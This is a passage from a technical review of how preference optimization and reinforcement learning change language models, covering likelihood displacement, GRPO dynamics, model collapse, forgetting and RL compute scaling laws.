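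As a remedy, the theory suggests training on the rejected answers as well during SFT, so that DPO no longer has to push down very unlikely answers. Ren and Sutherland tried this with a 1.8-billion-parameter model. Before DPO, the modified model won 47% of comparisons against the standard one. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge and 60% with Claude 3 Haiku. The most likely tokens also gained less probability during DPO, as intended. However, the modified model had seen twice as many answers during SFT, which could account for some of its advantage.

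### When a similar answer is the problem

A preferred answer can also lose probability for reasons other than squeezing. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call any such drop *likelihood displacement*. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) lists several other proposed causes, including the preceding SFT stage, limited model capacity and interference between training examples. To test whether such factors were necessary for displacement, Razin and colleagues trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers.

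The prompt gave a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 and the probability of "Yes" rose, which reversed the intended answer. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because much of the probability went to other spellings of "yes". The probability of the preferred answer fell similarly in models with no SFT stage.

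Both tokens have the same context here, so the cancellation in the last row of the table should have protected the preferred one. The difference lies in K. The toy classifier trained only its output layer, whereas a language model also changes the hidden vector h that feeds it. Each token v has an output vector W_v, and its logit is W_v·h. For any token other than the pair, the logit then changes by

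$$\Delta \ell_v \;\propto\; W_v\cdot\big(W_{y^+}-W_{y^-}\big).$$

Suppose output vectors have a single coordinate measuring agreement, which is +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". "No" minus "Never" is +0.5, which points towards "Yes". The change in h follows this difference, so it raises the logit of "Yes" by 0.5 units and lowers "No" by 0.5 and "Never" by 0.75. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens, as DPO requires, but "Yes" gains the most. The update to the output vectors favours "No", so the net result depends on which effect is larger.

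A more general condition for one small step appears in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025). Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the two answers. The preferred answer loses probability if

$$g^+\cdot g^- > \|g^+\|^2 .$$

Pushing down the rejected answer then takes more from the preferred answer than the direct push gives it. Razin and colleagues derived a score of the same form that is much cheaper to compute. Their *centered hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) replaces each gradient with H, the sum of the model's hidden vectors over the answer's tokens:

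$$\mathrm{CHES} = H^+\cdot H^- - \|H^+\|^2 .$$

Calculating CHES takes one pass through the data and no training. For each of several models, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a preference dataset by CHES, took five groups of 512 pairs from different points in the ranking, and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. The higher a group's score, the more probability the preferred answers lost, and for the lowest-scoring pairs they gained probability. The number of edits separating the two answers, which earlier work had proposed as a predictor, did not predict the losses.

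Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each prompt in a set of unsafe prompts, then used DPO to teach it to prefer refusals. Its refusal rate on those prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal relative to another. Because the model wrote the answers itself, the result shows that on-policy data are not enough to prevent displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate.

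### Remedies and other kinds of model

Many proposed remedies push the preferred answer up harder or push the rejected one down less. The simplest adds the SFT loss on the preferred answer to the DPO loss. In the refusal experiment, this kept refusals from falling, as filtering did, but increased them less. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, reweights the rejected answer using prior estimates of its quality, which helps when both answers are good. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty in the derivation of DPO. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to directions in which the loss curves sharply and uses an optimizer that avoids them.

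It is unclear whether developers should discard the pairs that cause displacement. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues against discarding them. Its method trains on the difficult pairs as part of a curriculum, and on Llama-3-8B it outperformed two methods that add a term to the DPO loss. Displacement is often harmless, since DPO improves general instruction following in many models. It matters more in mathematics, where few answers are correct and the lost probability is likely to go to a wrong one.

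The largest model in these tests is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which takes images as well as text. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, found that DPO for image captioning often pushed the top token's probability above 80%. The model's calibration error (the gap between its confidence and its accuracy) rose from 0.12 to 0.25. They added a smoother form of SFT and then multiplied the rejected answer's term in DPO by

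$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{average log-probability per token}-c}{\tau}\right),$$

where c is a threshold and τ sets how sharp the transition is. The weight approaches zero for rejected answers that are already very unlikely. This kept the top token at 50–60% and the calibration error at 0.08–0.10.

The captions also improved, scoring 142.6 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions, compared with about 137 for ordinary DPO. Replacing the adaptive weight with a constant lowered the score by only 1.1 points, but including the easiest rejected answers lowered it by 5.2. These results fit the squeezing account, though they suggest that leaving out those answers provides most of the benefit. *LeanPO* (2025) also reports displacement in models that take video, and argues that repetition between frames makes it worse.

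### How far ahead the account can predict

CHES is the best predictor here because it ranks training pairs before the run starts by how much damage they will do, and its rankings were correct on models with up to 8 billion parameters. It does not predict how far a probability will fall or which answers will gain probability. Razin and colleagues could derive which answers gain only for simple cases.

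The full formula is harder to use. K has to be computed from the actual model by multiplying two matrices, each with a row for every vocabulary token and a column for every weight. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 7 billion weights, each matrix has 700 trillion entries. Researchers therefore rely on approximations, such as looking only at the first token. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent. AdamW rescales each weight's gradient differently, which changes K.

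Even an exact K would describe only the next step. During SFT, similar answers rose and then fell, and during DPO the preferred answers often did the same, so extrapolating from the first few steps would have given the wrong final direction. Predicting the endpoint would require adding up the effects of every example as K, G and the probabilities change, which amounts to simulating the run. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) extends the framework to GRPO, where the training answers change as well.

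Researchers also have to choose in advance which answers to track. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tracked the probabilities of related and unrelated answers through a single DPO step. The related answers became more likely along with the preferred answer, while the unrelated ones barely changed. Tracking a small set of answers can confirm an expected side effect, but it can easily miss an unexpected one, such as emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

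## Reinforcement learning and other training on a model's own outputs

Most of the theory so far assumes that the training data stay fixed, but in reinforcement learning (RL) they change with the model. This dependence also limits what the model can learn, because an answer can change the weights only if the model produces it. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each of 512 problems at each of 200 training steps, or about 1.6 million answers. A solution with a probability of one in a billion would almost certainly not appear in such a run, so no reward could reinforce it directly. Davis and Recht (2025) point out in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that no refinement of the algorithm can overcome this limit if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce correct answers.

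*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) extends the formula of Ren and Sutherland to RL. The three factors remain, but the update now averages over answers from the current model and weights each one by its reward. Part of the kernel K is the inner product of the hidden vectors that feed the output layer. In two models with about 3 billion parameters, these vectors were fairly similar even for unrelated texts, with average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66. When the inner products are positive, this part of K raises a rewarded token more than any other token, whatever the context. Tomihari argues that RL therefore makes the model more confident and its answers less varied, since the model mostly samples tokens it already favours. The argument is incomplete, because these updates would cancel on average if every answer earned the same reward. The loss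 of variety must also depend on which answers earn rewards, or on chance in the sampling.

### One weight and one problem

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p, and a single weight φ controls this probability through p = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)). The derivative of log π with respect to φ is 1 − p for a correct answer and −p for a wrong one. Three common methods then move φ at different speeds:

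- Imitating correct answers means averaging the derivative over correct answers only, which gives dφ/dt = 1 − p.
- Plain policy gradient follows the average reward, which gives dφ/dt = p(1 − p).
- GRPO in its original form also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, √(p(1 − p)), which gives dφ/dt = √(p(1 − p)).

Multiplying by dp/dφ = p(1 − p) turns these into rates for p itself.

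| Method | dp/dt | Rate at p = 0.01 | Time from 0.01 to 0.5 | Time from 0.5 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating correct answers | p(1 − p)² | 0.0098 | 5.6 | 103 |
| Plain policy gradient | [p(1 − p)]² | 0.0001 | 108 | 108 |
| GRPO | [p(1 − p)]^1.5 | 0.001 | 20 | 20 |

Davis and Recht show that imitation of the model's own correct answers maximizes log p, plain policy gradient maximizes p, and GRPO maximizes 2 arcsin √p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. All three functions increase with p, so a sufficiently flexible model would end up at p = 1 with any of them. The methods differ in how fast they raise p on harder and easier problems. Under plain policy gradient, p rises about 640 times as fast on a problem where it is 0.5 as on one where it is 0.01. The ratio is about 130 for GRPO and 13 for imitation. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer log p or 2 arcsin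 √p to p as the objective.

These rates for imitation and GRPO assume very large groups of answers. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) makes the same qualification about the arcsine objective. In a group of G answers, every answer gets the same score with probability

$$p^G + (1-p)^G,$$

as Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, note. At p = 0.01 and G = 16 this is 85%, almost always because every answer is wrong, and the group then teaches the model nothing. The exact formulas of Davis and Recht for groups of 16 give a rate of about 0.0015 for imitation and 0.0004 for GRPO. Most of their advantage on hard problems disappears. Larger groups miss fewer rare successes but cost more to generate, and Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive a best group size that depends on the data and architecture but not on the length of training.

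*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) shows that plain policy gradient with a baseline effectively weights each prompt by p(1 − p), and GRPO by the square root of that. Both weights peak at p = 0.5. Mahrooghi and colleagues applied this by having a small model predict the spread of rewards for each problem, then training the main model on problems with a high predicted spread. On 3 million mathematics problems, all five models they tried became more accurate than with ordinary GRPO at the same number of steps. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, reached 52.6% instead of 48.3%. This supports the formula only moderately, because an earlier method that also selects problems of intermediate difficulty did worse than ordinary GRPO on four of the five models.

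### Self-training without a reward

A model can also train on its own outputs with no check on their quality. This happens on a large scale when developers collect web text that earlier models wrote. *Model collapse* is the loss of information over repeated rounds of such training.

A Gaussian distribution shows the basic mechanism. Each generation draws n samples from the current Gaussian and fits a new one to them. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance averages the squared distances from the sample mean. It is too small by a factor of 1 − 1/n on average, because the sample mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. After k generations the expected variance is

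$$\sigma_k^2 = \sigma_0^2\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{k}.$$

With 100 samples per generation, an average of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the variance remains after 100 generations. Most runs keep less than that, because a few runs that keep much more raise the average. The typical run, as measured by the geometric mean, keeps only about 13%.

Dividing by n − 1 to correct the variance estimate keeps the average variance constant across generations but does not prevent collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) proves that the variance still tends to zero in individual runs. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but the logarithm of that factor averages less than 0, so the variance shrinks over many generations.

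The number of generations before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size n. Suresh and colleagues also studied a model that knows only the frequency of each word. If a word occurs λ times in the original data, its chance of surviving k generations is at least 1 − e^(−λ/k). After 100 generations, a word that occurred 100 times has at least a 63% chance of surviving, while for a word that occurred once, the lower bound is only 1%. Rare words are lost first, which is consistent with an earlier finding by Shumailov and colleagues that the tails of the original distribution disappear. These rates are a poor guide to when a real language model would degrade, because it is far more complicated and its errors come from more than small samples.

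The usual reply to worries about collapse is that developers don't throw the old data away. Take a distribution with a known variance of 1 whose mean each generation has to estimate from 100 samples. If each generation trains only on the newest samples, it adds an independent error with variance 1/100, and after 100 generations the total is about 1, as large as the variance of the data. Now suppose each generation adds its 100 samples to a pool that still contains all the earlier ones, including the real data. The k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the pool, so its error contributes 1/k² as much variance. The total is

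$$\frac{1}{100}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\cdots\right) < 0.0165,$$

however many generations follow. Drawing more samples each time also helps. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) finds that the error grows without limit if the sample size stays fixed, and that increasing it slows the collapse.

RL usually discards old answers and samples new ones, which resembles the version that collapses. The reward adds outside information in every round, but it cannot preserve variety among answers that are all correct. Suppose two correct strategies, A and B, have their own logits and probabilities π_A > π_B, and the total chance of success is R. Plain policy gradient changes the gap between their logits at the rate

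$$\frac{d}{dt}(\phi_A-\phi_B) = (\pi_A-\pi_B)(1-R).$$

When two strategies earn the same reward, the more common one becomes even more common relative to the other. A KL penalty counteracts this by pulling the policy back towards the reference model's proportions.

### How far the success rate rises

With such a penalty, GRPO has a resting point above the starting success rate. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analyses repeated rounds in which the policy fully maximizes the GRPO objective before sampling new answers. For each problem, the success rate after round n satisfies

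$$\log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n} = \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{p_{n-1}(1-p_{n-1})+\varepsilon}},$$

where p_ref is the success rate of the reference model, β is the strength of the KL penalty, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The last term is always positive, so any fixed point lies above p_ref. Mroueh calls this *success amplification*. With p_ref = 0.2 and β = 1, the success rate jumps to 0.75 in the first round and then settles near 0.68. With p_ref = 0 it never moves.

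To test the theory, Mroueh trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems. Its average success rate on test problems rose from 21% to 37.5%, but it barely improved on problems it had never solved at the start. The theory correctly predicts an improvement but overestimates its size. At the experiment's β of 0.1, the formula puts the fixed point above 0.999 even for a problem that the starting model solves only once in 100,000 attempts. The theory allows any policy and solves every round exactly, whereas a real run takes a limited number of gradient steps with shared weights. The theory also leaves out clipping, which limits how much one round can change an answer's probability.

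Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, go on to model the path to the fixed point. Their *mean-field* assumption is that one number, the expected reward p, summarizes the whole policy and has a single stable value p*. Near that value, the distance e = p − p* follows the equation of a damped spring:

$$M\ddot e + C\dot e + Ke = \frac{\text{noise}}{\sqrt G}, \qquad M = \frac{1+\mu}{2\eta}+\frac{K\tau^2}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{1-\mu}{\eta}-K\tau .$$

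Here η is the learning rate, μ is the optimizer's momentum, K is the strength of the pull towards p*, and τ is the number of steps by which the model generating the answers lags behind the model being trained. The mathematical model predicts that the reward rises along a smooth curve, that group size affects the noise but not the average path, and that training becomes unstable when Kητ exceeds 1 − μ.

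Ghosh and colleagues trained three language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics, using groups of 4 or 16 answers. A slow-start curve with three fitted constants explained at least 91% of the variation in training reward, and the average curves were similar for both group sizes. However, the spread of rewards within a group depended on group size in a way the theory doesn't explain. All these runs were stable, so they provided no test of the instability threshold. The researchers tested it instead on a toy policy with eight possible answers. At small learning rates, the curves changed from smooth to oscillating near the predicted threshold. The oscillations then stayed bounded, whereas the equation predicts that they grow without limit.

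The good fit supports the spring equation less than it seems to. By the theory's own formulas, a small learning rate makes the spring heavily damped. With a momentum of 0.9, its inertia would fade after about ten steps, so inertia cannot explain a longer slow start. The one-weight example can explain it, because p changes slowly whenever it is close to zero. That example also shows that the same average success rate can rise at very different speeds, depending on how success is spread across problems. If every problem has p = 0.5, the average rises at 0.125 under GRPO. If half the problems have p = 0.01 and half have p = 0.99, the average is again 0.5 but rises at only 0.001. Since K comes from the early slope of the run itself, the model also can't forecast the curve before training starts.

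### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

A success rate doesn't show how a model solves problems, or what training on one problem does to others. To study this, Cheng and colleagues divide an answer into a strategy z, such as algebraic simplification or exhaustive search, and its execution y:

$$\pi(z,y\mid x) = \pi(z\mid x)\,\pi(y\mid x,z).$$

Each problem x has a frozen feature vector φ(x), and the logit of strategy z is θ_z·φ(x). Training changes θ_z but not the features. They also assume that the feature vectors of different training problems are orthogonal, so that each problem controls its own part of the update. A new problem x′ then inherits changes from training problem x_i according to their overlap,

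$$c_i = \frac{\phi(x')\cdot\phi(x_i)}{\|\phi(x_i)\|^2}.$$

Adding up the inherited changes in the logits gives the *transfer theorem*:

$$\pi_t(z\mid x') \;\propto\; \pi_0(z\mid x')\prod_i\left[\frac{\pi_t(z\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z\mid x_i)}\right]^{c_i}.$$

Suppose training on one problem makes algebra 100 times more likely relative to search. On a new problem with an overlap of 0.5, algebra becomes 10 times more likely relative to search. With a negative overlap, algebra becomes less likely relative to search.

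When the KL penalty is close to zero, only the strategies with the highest score remain at the end of training, in the same proportions as in the base model. A strategy's score is the sum of the overlaps c_i over the training problems it can solve. Suppose the base model would try search on a new problem with probability 0.6, algebra with 0.3 and a geometric argument with 0.1, and algebra and geometry tie for the highest score. After training, the probability of search is zero, while algebra has risen to 0.75 and geometry to 0.25. Assuming the model carries out each strategy perfectly, its success rate rises from 0.1 to 0.25 if only geometry works on this problem, but falls from 0.6 to zero if only search works.

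Because the features are frozen, this is a theory of lazy training and has the limits described earlier. The assumption that the features are orthogonal is harder to justify. Cheng and colleagues extend the result to linearly independent features, but their experiments use 48,000 training problems, and that many independent features need at least 48,000 dimensions. The hidden vectors of a model of this size have only a few thousand. The gradient features of lazy theory have enough dimensions, but they aren't guaranteed to be independent.

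They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on mathematics. They took 240 questions from six benchmarks and sampled 16 answers to each from Qwen before and after RL. Another language model described the strategy in each answer and grouped answers with the same strategy, without seeing which model had written them. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.78 for the drop. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while all 16 answers from the RL model used one of those three, binary search.

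In 12.7% of its answers, the RL model also used strategies that were missing from the base model's answers to the same question. These strategies were not necessarily new, because a strategy that the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether RL gives a model new reasoning abilities or only makes existing ones more likely, a debate summarized by Cheng and colleagues. They usually compare models by Pass@N, the share of problems solved at least once in N attempts. At large N this measures *coverage*, the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues (2025) found that RL models did better than their base models at small N but worse at large N, which suggests that RL reweights existing abilities and removes some of them. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that prolonged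 RL broadened coverage, especially where the base model started with little.

In the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, mathematics training produced both patterns:

| Model and benchmark | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, after RL | Pass@1024, base | Pass@1024, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
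| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |

Pass@1024 depends mostly on problems that a model almost never solves. A problem with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success contributes an expected 0.001 to Pass@1 and 0.64 to Pass@1024. RL can therefore raise the average success rate while lowering coverage, or the reverse. After RL, Gemma solved 14 BoxNet problems it had never solved before, but it lost more correct answers on the 16 it could already solve than it gained on the new ones.

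The results on AIME, a mathematics competition, are poor evidence for either side. Each year's test has 30 problems, and the fall in 2024 and the rise in 2025 each come from only two of them. The base model had solved one of the two problems lost in 2024 three times in 1,024 attempts, and the other once. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce about one correct answer in that many attempts. Wen and colleagues showed that checking the reasoning as well as the final answer can change comparisons of coverage.

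BoxNet is more convincing because a model has to plan how to move several boxes to their targets, which is much harder to do by luck. On one problem, Gemma went from no successes in 1,024 attempts to 749, although it had trained only on mathematics. There is also good evidence that training can make a model worse at problems it could already solve. A version of Qwen trained on both mathematics and code had a higher Pass@1 on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, but its coverage fell from 238 to 228 of the 377 problems. The base model had solved one of the lost problems in 375 of 1,024 attempts, but after training, every program the model wrote for it was too slow.

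The strategy model can explain gains and losses in coverage without any new strategies. Coverage grows when RL raises the probability of a rare strategy that works, and shrinks when RL suppresses the only one that works. Wider coverage therefore doesn't prove a new ability. But the strategy model assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot rule out new ones. Cheng and colleagues use it to interpret their results after the fact, not to predict from measured overlaps which problems a model will gain or lose.

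Whether RL teaches new abilities may also depend on what counts as an ability. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right with probability 0.1. It will solve the whole problem once in ten billion attempts on average. If RL on easier problems raises the probability of each step to 0.9, the model solves the problem 35% of the time. RL has only reweighted steps that the model could already take, yet no realistic amount of sampling from the base model would have produced the solution. Researchers can distinguish this from learning a new step in small experiments with controlled pretraining data, but not easily with coverage tests on existing models, because they rarely know exactly what the base model could do.

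### Why reinforcement learning tends to forget less

In earlier comparisons, Chu et al. and Huan et al. found that RL generalizes more widely than SFT. Chen et al. identified training on the model's own answers as a major reason for RL's resistance to forgetting.

Many policies can solve a given problem every time. The one closest to the base model, measured by KL(π‖π₀), is the base policy restricted to its correct answers. Its distance is −log p, where p is the base model's probability of answering correctly. For p = 0.25, this is about 1.4 nats. RL starts from the model's own answers and tends to stay near this policy. SFT pulls the model towards the teacher's answers, even if the model would rarely have written them.

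The strategy model gives a similar account. RL reinforces every strategy that solves the training problems, while SFT reinforces only the ones the teacher demonstrated. The student can lose a strategy that the teacher never used, even if it works and other tasks need it. On this account, forgetting depends on how well the teacher's strategies match the student's.

Cheng and colleagues compared RL with SFT on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B. These are some of the scores, in percent:

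| Benchmark | Qwen base | Qwen SFT | Qwen RL | Gemma base | Gemma SFT | Gemma RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (refusals) | 74.0 | 24.5 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 48.9 | 75.9 |

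SFT lowered Gemma's scores on all 14 benchmarks outside mathematics and Qwen's on ten of them. The teacher comes from the same family as Qwen, which fits the theory, but two students are too few to establish the pattern. Qwen's science score rose more with SFT than with RL, so SFT can also transfer well.

RL also caused forgetting. It lowered scores on six of the 14 benchmarks for Qwen and ten for Gemma, though most of the drops were much smaller. Some affected safety and reliability. Training on mathematics alone lowered Qwen's accuracy on refusals from 74.0% to 66.3%, and its score on a test of tool use fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. In one case it made the correct call, then invented further turns of the conversation and repeated the call, so its answer counted as wrong.

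The comparison probably exaggerates how much knowledge SFT destroys. After SFT, both models scored 0.0% on a yes-or-no test, far below chance, so they must have failed to answer in the expected form. SFT also used a learning rate 50 times higher than RL's and taught Qwen much more mathematics. Comparing the two methods at equal gains in mathematics, or at equal KL distance from the base model, would show how much of the difference comes from the source of the answers and how much from moving the model further.

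## Scaling laws for reinforcement learning compute

Developers have rapidly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for RL, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. OpenAI's o3 used more than ten times as much RL compute as o1. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, cite these figures to argue that RL needs forecasts like those for pretraining. They fit a curve to the early part of a run and extend it.

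### A curve with a ceiling

The quantity they forecast is the pass rate, the share of a model's answers that are correct. A pass rate cannot exceed 1, and it often levels off well below that. Khatri and colleagues therefore use a *log-sigmoid* law, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\mathrm{mid}}/C)^{B}}.$$

C is the compute spent so far and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches as compute grows without limit. C_mid is the midpoint, where the run has made half of its eventual gain. B sets the steepness. If f is the fraction of the eventual gain made so far, then

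$$\frac{f}{1-f} = \left(\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{mid}}}\right)^{B}.$$

Going from 10% to 90% of the gain multiplies the left side by 81, which takes 81 times as much compute if B = 1 and 9 times as much if B = 2. Each set of constants applies to one model, one dataset and one training recipe. Several researchers, including Cheng, Ghosh and their colleagues, have since derived similar curves from the dynamics of GRPO, but the constants still come from fitting.

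At compute far above the midpoint, the log-sigmoid approaches a power law, A − D/C^B, the usual form for pretraining. Khatri and colleagues also fitted that power law directly to a long run. Fitting it to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.0, while starting from 5,000 GPU-hours gave 0.74. The log-sigmoid gave 0.645 in both cases, close to the level near 0.65 where the real curve flattened.

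### The ScaleRL experiments

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 math problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of the problems and, every 100 steps, sampled 16 answers to each of these to measure the pass rate. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because early training was noisier and often deviated from the curve.

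"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" combines the best design choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and tests the scaling law on two long runs. The 8B model's run closely followed a curve fitted to its first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended to 100,000. The run for Llama-4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, closely followed a curve fitted to its first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000.

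These forecasts were easier than they may seem because the curves had already begun to flatten. According to the fitted constants, the 8B model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. Its pass rate rose by at most 0.03 over that stretch, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly as accurate. Scout went from 90% to 98% of its eventual gain, a rise in pass rate of at most 0.06. The runs confirm that the law predicts how a curve continues once it has begun to flatten, but they are weak evidence that developers can find the ceiling while the curve is still climbing steeply.

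The fitted constants are more useful for comparing settings:

| Run | Midpoint (GPU-hours) | Steepness B | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScaleRL, 8B model | 2,542 | 1.92 | 0.610 |
| with answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 1.89 | 0.645 |
| with a batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 10,909 | 1.70 | 0.645 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 4,242 | 1.65 | 0.710 |

Longer answers raise the ceiling but make the model slower to reach it. At 10,000 GPU-hours, the standard run has made 93% of its gain and the long-answer run only 44%. A developer who compared them at that point would pick the standard run, which has the lower ceiling. Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within 0.015 of each other, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

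Some changes to the algorithm also moved the ceiling. The machines that generate answers and those that update the weights compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit precision in the last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Two recent loss functions, CISPO and GSPO, also reached a much higher ceiling than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO. Khatri and colleagues conclude that other choices, such as how to average the loss over tokens, how to normalize advantages, and whether to penalize long answers, mainly affect speed.

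Their own results don't divide as cleanly. They list the choice of training problems among the factors that affect speed, yet dropping problems the model had nearly mastered also raised the fitted ceiling. In the main text, they report that PipelineRL, which sends out new weights mid-answer like Olmo 3's setup, has a similar ceiling to the older method, but in an appendix they report that the ceilings differ. When they reversed one choice at a time in the finished recipe, running each version for 16,000 GPU-hours, every ceiling stayed within the 0.02 margin, even in the runs without the better loss or the extra precision. Whether a choice moves the ceiling seems to depend on what else is in the recipe.

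The law also applies only to runs that stay stable. The starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of answers were hitting the length limit. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that sigmoids fit most RL runs but not the unstable ones, so for those it used the best score before the collapse as the ceiling. Developers can't predict such a collapse from a smooth early curve, so Khatri and colleagues advise them to watch how many answers get cut off.

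### A straight line in log compute

The main rival is a *log-linear* law,

$$R(C) = R_0 + b\,\log\frac{C}{C_{\mathrm{ref}}},$$

in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount to the reward. The constant C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through R₀. Near its midpoint a log-sigmoid is almost straight, so the two laws can fit the same data equally well. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses the line because its runs were too short to determine the ceiling. Its aim is to predict the reward after RL from the size of the model, the amount of pretraining data and the RL compute together.

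The choice matters once developers extrapolate. Suppose the true curve is a log-sigmoid with R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000, and someone draws a straight line through its values at 5,000 and 20,000:

| Compute | Log-sigmoid | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 20,000 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 40,000 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 100,000 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

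Between 5,000 and 20,000, the two differ by at most about 0.001, far less than the noise in a real run. At 100,000, the line is above the ceiling, and a developer who relied on it would pay for compute that yields almost no improvement.

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, use a third form. They call the share of wrong answers L and fit

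$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N},$$

where N is again the number of parameters. Larger models learn faster, but the advantage levels off as N grows. Tan and colleagues fitted the law to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, all trained on mathematics with GRPO, and correctly predicted the slope k for the 72-billion-parameter model. The same form fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters. This is valuable because the log-sigmoid law has no term for model size. But the formula sends the error to zero with enough compute, which amounts to assuming a ceiling of 1. Khatri and colleagues' long run contradicts that assumption, so the law probably describes the steep part of training and fails later.

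### How far the laws extrapolate

Cheng and colleagues compared the log-sigmoid and log-linear laws on their two GRPO runs of Qwen3-14B-Base, one on mathematics alone and one on mathematics and code. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The predictions matched the results well in mathematics but were less reliable in coding and planning. Scores on single benchmarks were noisier than the average.

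Neither law was the better predictor for both runs. The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off, as the log-sigmoid predicts. The laws are also hard to tell apart when extrapolated by only a factor of two. In the example above, they differ by only about 0.01 at 40,000, twice the last fitted point.

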